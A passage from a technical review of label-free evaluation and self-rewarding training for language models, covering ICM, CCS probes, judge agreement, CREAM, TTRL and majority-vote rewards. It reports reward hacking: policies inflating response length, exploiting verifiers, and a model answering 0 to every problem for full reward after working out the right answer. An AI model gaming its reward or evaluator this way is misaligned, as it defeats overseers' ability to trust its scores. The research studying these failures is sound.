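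**Reward modeling.** The same paper also reports results for reward models trained on comparisons collected for ChatGPT. With weak labels alone, students typically recovered only about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. The improvement reported for this task came from first training the student to predict the text of the responses, ignoring which ones people preferred. This raised recovery by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points. The large gains from the confidence loss were on the language tasks and shouldn't be assumed to apply to reward models.

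*Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025) applied the confidence loss to preference data, using models from the much smaller GPT-2 family and comparisons about harmlessness. The student improved slightly. The experiment used α = 0.2 because the small batches made the confidence term unstable. At that setting, a supervisor that is certain always outweighs the student, so the result is little evidence about a reward model trained to weight its own predictions more heavily than the supervisor's labels.

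Like the balance term, the half-and-half threshold would also do little for a reward model that subtracts scores.

### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, apply the idea of coherence to a whole set of labels. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), searches for labels that a pretrained language model finds easy to predict from one another. A set of labels D gets the score

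U(D) = α × Σ log P(label i | example i, all other labeled examples) − number of contradictions.

The first part is large when the model can confidently predict each label from the others. The second part uses simple rules, such as that two different answers to a math problem can't both be right, or that A and B can't each be better than the other.

Checking every possible set of labels would take far too long, so ICM builds one up gradually:

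1. Label a few examples at random, usually eight, and repair any contradictions.
2. Pick another example, which may already have a label, and let the model choose its label after reading the current set.
3. Repair any new contradictions by trying the consistent combinations and keeping the one with the highest score.
4. Keep the change if the score rises. If it falls, keep the change only sometimes, and less often as the search goes on.

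The occasional backward step helps the search escape a poor early guess. In one test where the first labels were all wrong, accuracy dropped only moderately.

Unlike CCS, ICM usually gets the direction of its labels right. The prompt contains the claim in words and the labels are "True" and "False," so reversing every label would conflict with what the model has learned about those words.

The table compares ICM with the best CCS probe and with training on outside labels. The experiments used Llama 3 models with 8 billion parameters for the first task and 70 billion for the next two.

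| Task | CCS | ICM | Outside labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this mathematics solution correct? | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct labels) |
| Is this answer true or a common myth? | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct labels) |
| Which response is more helpful and harmless? | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% (crowdworkers) |

ICM also worked as well as correct labels for guessing whether a man or a woman wrote a blog post, with an accuracy of about 80%. Human annotators reached 60%, so the method can bring out an ability that its users lack.

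When the researchers made sets of labels with the same accuracy as ICM's but with errors placed at random, those labels worked considerably worse than ICM's. The self-training experiments would suggest the opposite, since errors with a common cause should do more harm than scattered ones. The researchers suspect that ICM's labels fit the model's own understanding of the task better. In this comparison, the model saw the labeled examples in its prompt, where random errors may make it hard to tell what the task is.

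Wen and colleagues then used a version of ICM to label 5,000 pairs of responses, and trained a reward model based on Claude 4 Sonnet on the labeled pairs. A policy trained with this reward model did about as well on average as one trained with a reward model built from human labels. It scored higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code. The scores came from another reward model rather than directly from human raters.

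On RewardBench, the Sonnet reward model trained on 5,000 ICM labels beat one trained on 512 human labels by 6 points, but lost on average to one trained on 5,000 human labels. The 5,000 human labels made a clear difference on two difficult subsets, where the model trained on them reached 66% while most of the others were close to chance.

Wen and colleagues demonstrated a clear limit of the method with poems. They imagined a user who likes poems about the sun, built pairs in which only one poem contained the word "sun," and counted that poem as the better one. They asked the model only which poem was better. ICM did no better than chance. Any labels that followed the model's usual standard for a good poem would have been coherent, and nothing in the unlabeled pairs indicated this user's taste.

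Mutual prediction can also collapse into giving every example the same label, such as "True," because each label is then easy to predict from the rest. Without the rule against contradictions, this almost always happened on the helpfulness comparisons but rarely on the questions about common myths.

### Scoring many solutions together

Gadetsky and colleagues met the same collapse in their step-level verifier, which they train on mathematics solutions without marking any step as right or wrong. The task is to guess j, the position of the first wrong step, or to conclude that no step is wrong. A language model reads the solution with a plus sign after each step before j and a minus sign after step j. If pₜ⁺ and pₜ⁻ are the probabilities it gives to those signs after step t, the score of the guess is

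log pⱼ⁻ + Σ log pₜ⁺ over all steps t before j.

If the guess is that every step is right, the first term drops out and the sum covers the whole solution.

The joint score averages this over about 13 solutions placed one after another in the same prompt, so the model judges each solution after reading the proposed marks on the earlier ones, which serve as examples. A second network, built on the same model, learns through reinforcement learning to propose positions with high joint scores.

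This joint prompt can reward repeated labels even when they are wrong. Once several solutions have an error marked in the first step, the model predicts another one there, whether or not the step is wrong. Similarly, once several solutions have no errors marked, it predicts none in the next. The researchers subtract a penalty when more than roughly three quarters of a batch falls into these two patterns.

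The table shows results on ProcessBench, a benchmark for finding the first wrong step. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed solutions and accuracy on correct ones. The prompted judge is the same language model, scoring one solution at a time.

| Problems | Prompted judge | Trained verifier |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 49.8 | 58.3 |
| MATH (competition) | 42.8 | 52.6 |
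| OlympiadBench | 29.4 | 42.7 |
| Omni-MATH | 26.6 | 39.8 |

The gain was largest on flawed Omni-MATH solutions, but even there the verifier missed the first error or put it in the wrong place about two thirds of the time.

The researchers tried three values for γ, the weight on the objective's entropy bonus. With γ = 1, the verifier assigned almost full confidence to its guesses by step 400 and reached the highest joint score of the three. With γ = 9, it stayed close to guessing at random. They chose γ = 3, which let entropy fall gradually.

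A developer who looked only at the training score would have picked the first version. Gadetsky and colleagues suspect that it had overfitted to accidental patterns in the score. The comparison shows that a better score on a label-free objective can accompany the premature certainty the researchers wanted to avoid. It doesn't show how much harm that certainty did, because it tracks entropy and the joint score, not the accuracy of the three verifiers.

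At picking the best of eight solutions, the verifier did about as well as one with the same design trained on human step labels. Their average accuracies over three benchmarks were 60.1% and 60.0%, respectively. However, this test separates verifiers poorly, since all ten in the comparison scored between 60.0% and 60.8%. Perfect selection would have scored 69.1%.

Reinforcement learning produced a larger difference. When the policy was a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, the run using the verifier trained on human labels collapsed within 50 training steps, while the run using the unsupervised verifier didn't collapse. With a general model of the same size, both runs eventually failed. After about 30 training steps with the human-label verifier, the policy was writing empty or meaningless responses. With the unsupervised verifier, it took about 100 training steps to fail, and the policy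 then wrote one sensible solution step and stopped. The human labels were presumably more accurate, so accuracy on labeled steps doesn't fully predict how easily a policy can exploit a verifier.

### Agreement between judges

Several judges can also check one another. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) observe in *UDA* that language models often misjudge their own answers. On the researchers' prompts, models' ratings of themselves ranged from 21% below to 56% above the other judges' average.

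Each of ten judges compares answers from several models and keeps an Elo rating for each model. A small network adjusts how far each comparison moves the ratings and replaces the judge's all-or-nothing verdict with a graded one. Its inputs include how similar each answer is to the judge's own answer to the same prompt, which can reveal that the judge favors its own output. The network trains without human labels, mainly by pulling each judge's ratings toward the average of all the judges' original ratings.

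On 100 new prompts, this reduced the spread between judges' ratings by 63.4%. The average correlation with human rankings rose from 0.65 to 0.81. Some judges had overrated themselves and others underrated themselves, so averaging could cancel many of their errors.

A bias that all the judges share doesn't cancel. Write judge k's rating of a model as

true quality + c + eₖ,

where c is an error common to every judge and eₖ is the judge's own. The differences between judges depend only on the eₖ terms. Perfect agreement would remove those differences and leave c as it was.

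Suppose nine judges overrate a long-winded model by 50 points and a tenth judge rates it correctly, so the average rating is 45 points too high. If all ten move to the average, they no longer disagree, but each is now wrong by 45 points, including the one that was right. The total error is still 450 points.

This example is consistent with the paper's theorem that, in a simplified model, moving toward the average never increases the judges' total expected error. The total can stay the same while the best judge gets worse. Zhang and colleagues warn that a bias shared by most judges, such as a preference for wordy answers, may become stronger, and that unusually accurate judges may lose some accuracy.

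Self-Consistent Internal Rewards applies the idea of agreement to evaluators inside a single language model, where shared errors seem even more likely.

### Three harder tests

Most of the encouraging results above come from convenient datasets. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) point out in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that such datasets often have balanced answers, questions with clear answers, and no feature more prominent than the truth. They built datasets that lack each of these advantages.

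They used Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters and two kinds of existing method:

- **Prompting.** The model answers directly, or after reading examples that carry its own earlier labels. Repeating the second procedure several times gives labels about as accurate as ICM's at a much lower cost.
- **Probes.** The researchers trained probes with CCS and PCA. They also trained one with labels on an easy task, comparing numbers, to see whether it would work on harder ones.

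The comparison used random probes and random labels as a lower bound and methods with correct labels as an upper bound. It didn't include the weak-to-strong confidence loss or any method that retrains the whole language model. It somewhat favors the unsupervised probes, because the researchers used test labels to decide which end of each scale meant "true."

In the first dataset, the task is to pick the correct one of two solutions to a grade-school math problem. In one version, the prompt adds that a professor got a certain answer, which matches one of the solutions at random. This addition lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. Less prominent features had smaller effects. Extra punctuation in one solution usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of verb tense usually changed it by less than 2.

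Another test used political statements with two unrelated labels, one for factual correctness and one for political leaning. Every method tracked leaning when prompted for it. When prompted for correctness, all except groups of PCA probes still tracked leaning more closely. Similarly, when prompted to judge whether online comments were sexually explicit, most methods tracked toxicity at least as well as explicitness.

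**Imbalanced data.** Someone looking for rare failures will mostly have examples of normal behavior. Canavan and colleagues varied the share of correct mathematics solutions in the training data from 0% to 100%. They measured each method's AUROC, the chance that it scores a random correct solution higher than a random incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5.

With only incorrect solutions, CCS and PCA did at least as well as on balanced data. This is surprising, because every version ending in "True" is then false and every version ending in "False" is true, so subtracting each group's average should remove the information about truth along with the final word. With only correct solutions, both methods did much worse, as expected.

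A second test used sequences of computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran a harmless imitation of malware. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, only the probe trained on number comparisons had an AUROC above 0.75. The imbalance couldn't affect this probe because it wasn't trained on those sequences. Its AUROC was 0.87 with the larger model but only 0.67 with the smaller one.

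**Questions that deserve uncertainty.** The third dataset mixes mathematics solutions with political value claims, such as that the law should treat gun ownership as a basic liberty. A good judge would give firm scores to the mathematics and middling scores to the value claims. The researchers measured this by

relative confidence = ½ Var(G) / Var(X),

where G is the set of scores on mathematics and X is an equal mixture of both kinds of score. The measure is 50% if the two sets of scores have the same distribution, and approaches 100% if the value claims all score close to the mathematics average.

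Some methods had an AUROC above 0.8 on the mathematics, but no method without correct labels for this task reached a relative confidence of 60%. If both sets have the same average, 60% means the mathematics scores are only about 22% more spread out than the political ones. The methods were therefore often about as confident in political values as in arithmetic.

The measure also falls when the two sets have different averages, so a low value can have a cause other than overconfidence. CCS, for example, partly sorted the examples by which dataset they came from. Self-labeled prompting was a clearer case of overconfidence, because it ranked the mathematics well and still gave firm scores to the value claims. The mixture is artificial, but a judge asked to grade both proofs and advice would get a similar one.

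Sharpening would probably make this failure worse. A value claim with no correct answer should score near a tie, but the confidence term in CCS penalizes near-ties most.

The researchers tried two remedies. The first combines many random probes or PCA directions into a single score, in the hope that some of them follow the truth. They set the weights either by making each probe agree with the majority or by favoring those that did well on the number comparisons. The second trains one probe on the CCS loss and the labeled number comparisons together, so that the labels can rule out irrelevant features.

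Both helped in some cases, with groups of PCA probes the exception on the political statements, but neither was reliable. On the command sequences, adding the CCS loss to the number comparisons apparently made results worse, since the comparisons alone scored 0.87 with the larger model and no other method scored above 0.75 on the imbalanced data.

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) had proposed a different fix. CCS removes the most prominent difference between the two versions of a question, the final word, but the next most prominent difference may not be the truth either. So the method sorts the pairs into clusters and subtracts the averages within each cluster. When Canavan and colleagues tried it on the problems with the professor's answer, it did not appreciably improve either CCS or PCA.

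## Training the evaluator and the graded model together

In the experiments above, evaluators usually trained on responses that stayed the same. During reinforcement learning the responses change too, because the policy learns from the evaluator's grades. If the evaluator also trains on the new responses, the two models form a loop:

1. The policy writes several responses to each prompt.
2. The evaluator grades them.
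3. The policy trains to make the highly graded responses more likely.
4. The evaluator trains on its own verdicts about the new responses, and the loop starts again.

### How an error becomes a target

A policy can also exploit a frozen evaluator. If a frozen reward model slightly favors long responses, the policy will tend to write longer ones, but the reward for each extra hundred words stays the same. In the loop, step 4 can increase that reward.

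In the earlier example of the drifting judge, the weight on each feature grows at a rate proportional to that feature's variance while the judge's scores are small. Suppose the policy solves half of its problems and its response lengths have a standard deviation of 50 words. Correctness, counted as 0 or 1, and length, measured in hundreds of words, then both have a variance of 0.25, so sharpening strengthens both weights at the same rate.

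Now suppose the policy improves until it solves 90% of the problems, while its responses become twice as long and twice as varied in length. The variance of correctness falls to 0.09 and the variance of length rises to 1. If the two features are unrelated, sharpening strengthens the weight on length about 11 times as fast as the weight on correctness.

Even random errors in the evaluator's verdicts can become training targets for the policy. For example, numerical noise may determine which of two equally good responses wins. If the evaluator is frozen, such errors favor different features on different pairs and mostly average out. But if the evaluator is still training and a developer turns the verdict into a hard label, the policy learns to write more responses like the winner, and the evaluator's next batch of training data contains more of them.

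### One model in both roles

The evaluator and the graded model are most closely linked in self-rewarding language models, which Yuan and colleagues proposed in 2024. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure. The model writes several responses to each prompt, scores them using a judging prompt, and then trains on pairs in which one response scored higher. The trained model then repeats these steps in the next round.

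The training step uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. DPO defines a response's score as

r(x, y) = β ln[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)],

where π is the current policy, π_ref is a fixed reference model and β is a constant. The loss is the usual −ln sigmoid(m), with m as the gap between two such scores. A policy trained with DPO is therefore also a reward model, and raising a response's score is the same thing as making it more likely relative to the reference model.

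A self-rewarding model thus contains two evaluators, the prompted judge and the implicit reward model that DPO defines. Zhou and colleagues compared them in a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and found that the two evaluators disagreed on 48% to 52% of pairs in every round, about what would be expected by chance. On a subset of RewardBench, the prompted judge was right only about half the time.

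A stronger starting model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, did seem to improve. The table shows its win rates on AlpacaEval 2 under plain self-rewarding.

| Round | Win rate | Length-adjusted win rate | Response length, relative to start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 16.1% | 23.5% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 26.1% | 26.7% | 1.24 |
| 2 | 27.2% | 24.8% | 1.58 |
| 3 | 28.4% | 24.0% | 1.85 |

After the first round, the raw win rate kept rising while the adjusted win rate fell almost back to its starting value. Zhou and colleagues conclude that length bias may have produced a false improvement.

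### Softer labels in CREAM

*CREAM* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2024) attributes this kind of decline to the labels. A model's responses to one prompt are often about equally good, but self-rewarding still labels one as better and trains the model on that label as if it were certain.

Their version uses the implicit reward model as the evaluator, since small models judge poorly when prompted. It ranks five responses to each prompt and pairs the best with the worst. The previous round's model ranks the same five responses. Let C be the share of response pairs that the two versions put in the same order, averaged over all prompts. The loss for a best-worst pair with score gap m is

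−C ln sigmoid(m) − (1 − C) ln sigmoid(−m),

which gives a push of C − sigmoid(m). With a hard label, C would be 1 and the push would never reach zero. After CREAM's first self-rewarding round, C was 0.73. The push is then zero at a gap of about 1.0, and training narrows any gap wider than that. This is the opposite of sharpening.

The table shows average accuracy on five question-answering tasks for Llama-3, which started at 80.2%.

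| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain self-rewarding | 81.0% | 80.7% | 79.3% | 75.6% | 68.6% |
| CREAM | 81.7% | 83.4% | 83.7% | 83.1% | 82.7% |

Plain self-rewarding caused no apparent harm for two rounds, then seriously hurt performance. With Llama-2, a weaker model, the harm came sooner: accuracy fell from 49.4% to 40.1% in two rounds, while CREAM reached 50.5%. An external reward model, helped by the tasks' own labels, reached 59.4%, so the main benefit of CREAM's softer labels for Llama-2 was preventing harm.

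The plain method's rankings were unstable. After its first round with Llama-3, the new model chose the same best and worst responses as its predecessor on only 3% of prompts, below the 5% expected from random rankings of five responses. With CREAM, the two models matched on 19% of prompts after the first round and 59% after the second.

But rankings can be stable without being accurate. Two successive models that both favor long responses will rank many pairs the same way, which raises C and hardens the labels. C rose to 0.92 after CREAM's second round, which widens the zero-push gap to 2.4. C is also an average over all prompts, so the method softens every label by the same amount, whether the two responses are equally good or one is clearly better.

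### Sharpening two evaluators toward each other

Self-Consistent Internal Rewards, the method of Zhou and colleagues, goes the other way and makes the verdicts firmer. Let P be the implicit reward model's probability that the first response is better and Q the prompted judge's. On each unlabeled pair, the loss is

[P is confident] × (KL(Q ‖ P) + H(Q)) + [Q is confident] × (KL(P ‖ Q) + H(P)).

Each bracket equals 1 if that evaluator gives either response a probability above 0.7, and 0 otherwise. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are equal, and H is the entropy from earlier. Within each term, training holds the confident evaluator's probability fixed and changes only the other evaluator's.

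The researchers added the entropy so that the evaluators couldn't satisfy the loss by both answering 0.5. It does more than that. The divergence KL(Q ‖ P) already contains −H(Q), so adding H(Q) cancels it and leaves

−Q ln P − (1 − Q) ln(1 − P).

Zhang and Boykov proposed this swapped loss for noisy pseudo-labels. Here, one evaluator supplies the label for the other, and the loss pushes the judge's gap by Q(1 − Q) ln(P/(1 − P)).

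Suppose P = 0.8 and Q = 0.6. The push on the judge is 0.33, compared with 0.24 from the divergence alone. Once the judge also reaches 0.8, the evaluators agree and the push from the divergence falls to zero. The entropy term still contributes 0.22, the same push as plain entropy minimization at 0.8. The loss first brings the evaluators together and then drives both toward certainty, whether or not their shared verdict is right.

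The method also limits what the policy learns from this. At every step, both evaluators relabel each pair, and the policy trains with DPO only on pairs where their verdicts match. Zhou and colleagues average the judge's verdicts over two prompts and both response orders, which reduces position bias.

Each of three rounds used 4,000 prompts with no human preference labels. The table shows AlpacaEval 2 results for the weaker Mistral model.

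| Round | Length-adjusted win rate | Raw win rate | Response length, relative to start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10.8% | 6.0% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 14.5% | 11.1% | 1.40 |
| 2 | 18.5% | 17.0% | 1.84 |
| 3 | 24.9% | 23.9% | 2.04 |

Plain self-rewarding ended at 10.7% on the adjusted measure, and training with an external Skywork reward model ended at 15.9%. Accuracy on a knowledge test and on grade-school mathematics hardly changed.

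Even so, the responses doubled in length. In the third round, Zhou and colleagues subtracted a penalty proportional to length from the evaluators' scores. Length grew by 11% in that round. Without the penalty, it would have grown by 19%, and the adjusted win rate would have been lower, at 23.4%. To design such a penalty, developers must know in advance which spurious feature to expect, and they can't learn this from the loss.

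It is hard to tell how much the entropy term contributed. The ablation repeats only the last round, each time leaving out one component. When the whole consistency loss was left out, the win rate still rose from 18.5% to 22.7%, about two thirds of the full method's gain in that round. But the model had already trained on the loss for two rounds, and none of the runs removed the entropy term while keeping the divergence term.

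The researchers also found that the two evaluators were more accurate on the pairs where they agreed than either was on all pairs. This supports using agreement as a filter, but it is weaker evidence about sharpening, because the set of agreed pairs changes as the loss forces more agreement.

CREAM moves verdicts closer to a tie and Self-Consistent Internal Rewards moves them further from one, yet both beat plain self-rewarding. Their experiments used different models and benchmarks, so the results don't show which direction is better. Both methods compare two sets of verdicts before relying on a label, which may matter more than how decisive the verdicts are.

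### Votes and confidence as rewards

For problems with short final answers, a developer can build an evaluator from the policy's own answers. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) samples 64 solutions to each problem, takes the most common final answer as the label, and rewards solutions that match it. The votes change as the policy changes.

Their main results come from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model. They trained it separately on each benchmark's unlabeled questions and tested it on the same questions.

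| Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 12.9% | 40.2% |
| AMC (easier competition mathematics) | 35.6% | 68.1% |
| MATH-500 | 46.7% | 83.4% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 29.1% | 27.7% |

Rewarding the most common answer is pseudo-labeling applied to a policy. If each problem had its own adjustable probabilities, training would make the most common answer the only answer. Final accuracy would then equal the share of problems on which the most common answer was correct before training. On AIME, that share was 37%, close to the final accuracy of 40.2%, so much of the improvement could have come from making the model give its most common answer every time.

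But some of the improvement must have another source, because a smaller model's accuracy on AMC after training was more than 20 points above that of the starting model's vote. As with the toy judge's pairs, learning from one problem can correct the vote on another.

*Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) rewards low entropy directly, without a vote. Entropy here is the model's uncertainty about each next token (a word or part of one), averaged over the response. The paper compares several rewards for training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Self-certainty, another confidence measure, is high when the next-token probabilities are far from uniform.

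| Reward | Average over five benchmarks | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 50.2% | 11.0% |
| Correct answer format | 52.8% | 15.6% |
| Random, 0 or 1 | 52.8% | 15.6% |
| Self-certainty | 55.5% | 20.0% |
| Majority vote | 55.9% | 17.2% |
| Low entropy | 57.7% | 27.0% |

Random or format-only rewards produced about a third of the gain that rewarding low entropy did. The remaining gain is real on these benchmarks, but low entropy's lead over majority voting comes entirely from AIME, which has 30 problems. On the other four benchmarks, voting averaged 65.6% and low entropy 65.4%.

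For most of these benchmarks, the model was trained and tested on the same questions. The exception is GSM8K, which has separate training problems. On GSM8K, rewarding low entropy raised a Mistral model's accuracy from 38.1% to 49.2%, compared with 39.3% for the format reward. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, already at 90.6%, gained only half a point from the low-entropy reward.

### When every answer is the same

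A majority vote gives full reward to a policy that solves every problem, but also to one that gives the same answer to every problem. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) observed Qwen2.5-Math-7B change from solving problems to giving the same answer to all of them. They trained it on majority votes over 32 solutions per problem and tested it on competition problems outside the training data.

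On two training sets, the model did about as well as one trained on correct answers. On DAPO, a harder set of about 17,000 problems, it did as well only at first. Its accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at roughly three quarters of what training on correct answers eventually achieved, and then collapsed. The reward jumped at the same moment. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by a final answer that barely depended on the problem. The same collapse occurred on the easier MATH problems after more than two passes through the data.

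In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B on science problems with majority voting. Accuracy improved at first, then collapsed after about 500 steps. The paper reports that by step 846 the model gave 0 as its final answer to every problem and received full reward, because all its responses agreed.

The paper prints two of these responses, one to a problem about how much sucrose to dissolve in water and the other to a problem about a wheel's maximum speed. In both, the model worked out the correct result in its reasoning and then gave 0 as the final answer. The model apparently could still solve these problems, but the reward no longer depended on the solution.

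Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, had already pointed out that answering 0 to every mathematics problem would score well under voting. Their reward also depends on the steps of a solution. It uses how likely the model finds each candidate answer after each step, and it is higher when the steps point early and steadily to the final answer. A solution that derives 68.4 grams and then answers 0 should score badly. But a policy could presumably learn to write steps that make 0 look likely from the start, which would also score well.

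Another possible defense is a balance term over answers. It would penalize a policy for giving the same answer to many different problems, but not for giving a different wrong answer to each one.

Small datasets seem to be safer. When Shafayat and colleagues trained on the 30 AIME problems themselves, the model's solutions to nearly every problem came to agree on an answer, but its accuracy stayed high. Once all the solutions to a problem agree, they all get the same reward, so the policy has nothing more to learn from it. A large dataset keeps supplying problems on which the answers still differ, and a policy can raise its reward on all of them by learning to give the same answer to every problem. This may be why TTRL's short runs on individual benchmarks looked stable.

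### Evidence that the loop is responsible

Shafayat and colleagues tested whether the votes caused the collapse just by being wrong so often. They took the votes once, from the original model, and kept those labels for the whole run. Training became much more stable and reached about the same accuracy as it had with updated votes. The fixed labels contained all the original model's mistakes, but habits the policy picked up during training couldn't change the labels.

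In noise experiments that support the same conclusion, Rahman and colleagues replaced a share of the correct answers with the model's own most frequent wrong answer, chosen before training. Qwen models on mathematics and science kept improving with up to 70% of the labels corrupted, but a general Qwen model collapsed on science when votes supplied the labels. A policy can apparently tolerate many wrong labels if those labels stay fixed during training.

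Self-certainty measures the policy's current confidence, so it has no labels to freeze. In Rahman and colleagues' experiments, it led to collapse with every combination of model and subject. Even the mathematics model that trained stably on votes collapsed after about 200 steps. Prabhudesai and colleagues had reported gains from self-certainty. The length of training and the choice of models and problems may partly explain the difference.

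Training on easier problems also helped. Shafayat and colleagues kept the third of DAPO problems on which the original model's votes agreed most, which requires no labels. The model trained on these problems did not collapse in three passes and reached about the same accuracy as one trained on the full set with correct answers. The researchers also suggest stopping training early, which requires a small labeled set.

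### Why training on wrong votes can work

One explanation for the early success is that the policy's confidence matches correctness when training begins. If the correct answer is already the most common one on most problems, training the policy to give its most common answers more often raises accuracy. This fits the success on easy problems and TTRL's results by difficulty, where a small model gained 45 points on the easiest MATH-500 problems and 17 on the hardest.

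It fits the AIME results less well, since 63% of the first votes there were wrong. Zuo and colleagues explain these results by "lucky hits," in which a wrong answer wins the vote but a response with a different wrong answer still correctly gets a reward of 0. At the start of training, 92% of the rewards were correct despite the wrong votes.

That figure can be high even when the rewards favor a wrong answer. Suppose the most common answer is wrong and a share w of the responses gave it, while a share c gave the correct answer. The rewards are wrong for those two groups, so the accuracy of the rewards is 1 − w − c. In the AIME experiment, the most common answer initially made up 16.6% of responses. If w = 0.166 and c = 0.02, 81% of the rewards are correct, but every response that gets a reward of 1 is wrong.

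GRPO, the algorithm in these experiments, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward. Here that average is w, the share of responses with the winning answer. GRPO therefore pushes up each response with the winning answer in proportion to 1 − w and pushes down every other response in proportion to w. Because the winning answer is wrong in this case, training makes it more likely and the few correct responses less likely. As the policy settles on the winning answer, w grows and the rewards become less accurate. At w = 0.9, at most 10% of them are correct.

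Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *From the Inside Out*, also dispute the "lucky hit" reading. When they trained Qwen2.5-7B on AIME problems using the vote, the share of responses that agreed with the vote rose much faster than under training with correct answers, but accuracy leveled off after about 125 steps. Across three benchmarks, training on the vote raised average accuracy from 33.2% to 51.6%, while training on correct answers reached 78.7%. The 78.7% is an upper bound, since a model can memorize the answers to questions it will be tested on. Their own method, which weights votes by confidence and makes smaller updates on problems where the responses give very few distinct answers, added about two points to the average.

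Errors on different problems may also cancel out. Prabhudesai and colleagues suggest this for random rewards, where updates from correct responses may add up while those from incorrect ones point in different directions. The same reasoning can apply to votes. Suppose the votes are correct on 40 of the 100 problems in a batch. Each correct vote moves the parameters one unit in a shared direction, toward better reasoning, and each wrong vote moves them one unit in a different random direction. The correct votes add up to 40 units and the 60 wrong ones to only about √60 ≈ 8 units, so the policy improves even though most of its labels are wrong.

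Wrong votes no longer cancel if they have something in common. If all 60 favor a round number, or the answer 0, they add up to 60 units and outweigh the correct votes. Even ten such votes per batch would push the policy steadily in the same direction. Because the policy supplies the next votes, a small common error can grow until it becomes the majority answer on most problems. Cancellation could explain both the early gains and the later collapse, but nobody measured the directions of the updates in these experiments.

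The two explanations predict different results on hard problems. If the outcome depends on initial confidence, a policy should get worse wherever most of its first votes are wrong. If errors cancel, it could still improve there, provided the wrong answers are scattered for unrelated reasons. The corrupted-label experiments favor cancellation, since Qwen models improved when most labels were wrong. But some of that improvement may also have occurred with random rewards.

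The model's earlier training seems to matter under either explanation. In the study by Rahman and colleagues, majority voting helped only mathematics-specialized Qwen models. A small Llama model got worse as its reward rose. It also reached full reward quickly on small labeled datasets, often with reasoning that didn't support its answers, which suggests it was memorizing the labels.

The researchers partly repaired this by training the base version of that Llama model on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and then on 43,500 solutions with their reasoning written out. Majority voting then improved the model's accuracy. The same preparation without the written reasoning didn't work. Although the votes didn't rely on known correct answers, the preparation did, because the researchers kept only solutions that reached the correct answer. They also used correct answers to select the problems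 for reinforcement learning, removing any that the starting model always or never solved.

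## Detecting the damage and limiting it with a few labels

Without labels, a developer can track a judge's average entropy, how often its verdicts agree with one another, and how widely its scores spread. These numbers improve during sharpening whether the verdicts get better or worse. The drifting judge's mean confidence rose from 51% to 75% while its accuracy fell from 88% to 53%, and the policy that answered 0 to every science problem was perfectly consistent. Adding evaluators, as with the groups of unsupervised probes, doesn't solve this problem, because they may all rely on the same wrong feature.

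A sudden change can still be a useful warning. In the experiments by Shafayat and colleagues, the reward jumped just as accuracy collapsed. But a judge that drifts slowly toward favoring longer answers produces no jump, and a jump alone doesn't show whether the change was an improvement.

### Why unlabeled data can't settle accuracy

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that a developer can't estimate an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on new data without assumptions about the shift, even with complete knowledge of the old labeled data and plenty of new unlabeled data. The assumptions must be strong enough to determine how the new labels depend on the inputs.

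A made-up judge shows why. It accepts a mathematics solution whenever the solution shows its working. In the old labeled data, half the solutions are correct, and 90% of the correct ones and 30% of the incorrect ones show their working, so the judge is right 80% of the time. The policy then changes, and the share of solutions that show their working rises from 60% to 84%. At least three explanations fit:

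| What changed | Correct solutions | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The policy solves more problems but shows its working as before in right and wrong solutions | 90% | 88% |
| More solutions show their working, and those that do are right as often as before | 65% | 77% |
| The policy solves as many problems as before but now shows its working in 78% of wrong solutions | 50% | 56% |

The judge receives the same mix of solutions in all three cases. Statisticians call the first case label shift and the second covariate shift, and each has a standard correction. Garg and colleagues use a similar example to show that a method that works for one gives wrong estimates for the other. The third case is neither, and reinforcement learning could easily produce it, because this judge rewards any solution that shows its working.

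Their own estimator, Average Thresholded Confidence, assumes that the link between confidence and correctness still holds after the shift. It uses old labeled data to find the confidence threshold at which the share of predictions below the threshold equals the error rate. It then estimates the error rate on new data as the share of new predictions below that threshold. Its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods across many datasets and kinds of shift.

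In those experiments, the classifier stays fixed. Sharpening breaks the method because it raises confidence directly. For the drifting judge, a threshold chosen before training would give an estimated final accuracy above 99%, when the true accuracy is 53%. A developer could use the old labels to reset the threshold after each update, but the estimate would still fail if the policy had learned to write errors that the judge confidently accepts.

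### Pairs with a known answer

Pairs whose correct verdict is already known are more informative. Bharadwaj and colleagues made such pairs by rewriting responses to change one feature at a time. They point out that a correlation between a feature and the scores isn't enough, because it can mix up the effects of several features.

*DynaCF* (2026) takes pairs that already have a preferred response and rewrites that response to neutralize its formatting, wordiness or tone. It leaves the rejected response unchanged, then measures how much the score gap changes and whether the verdict flips. The flip rate is the safer measure for a judge under sharpening, because multiplying every score by five makes each change in the gap five times as large but flips no verdicts.

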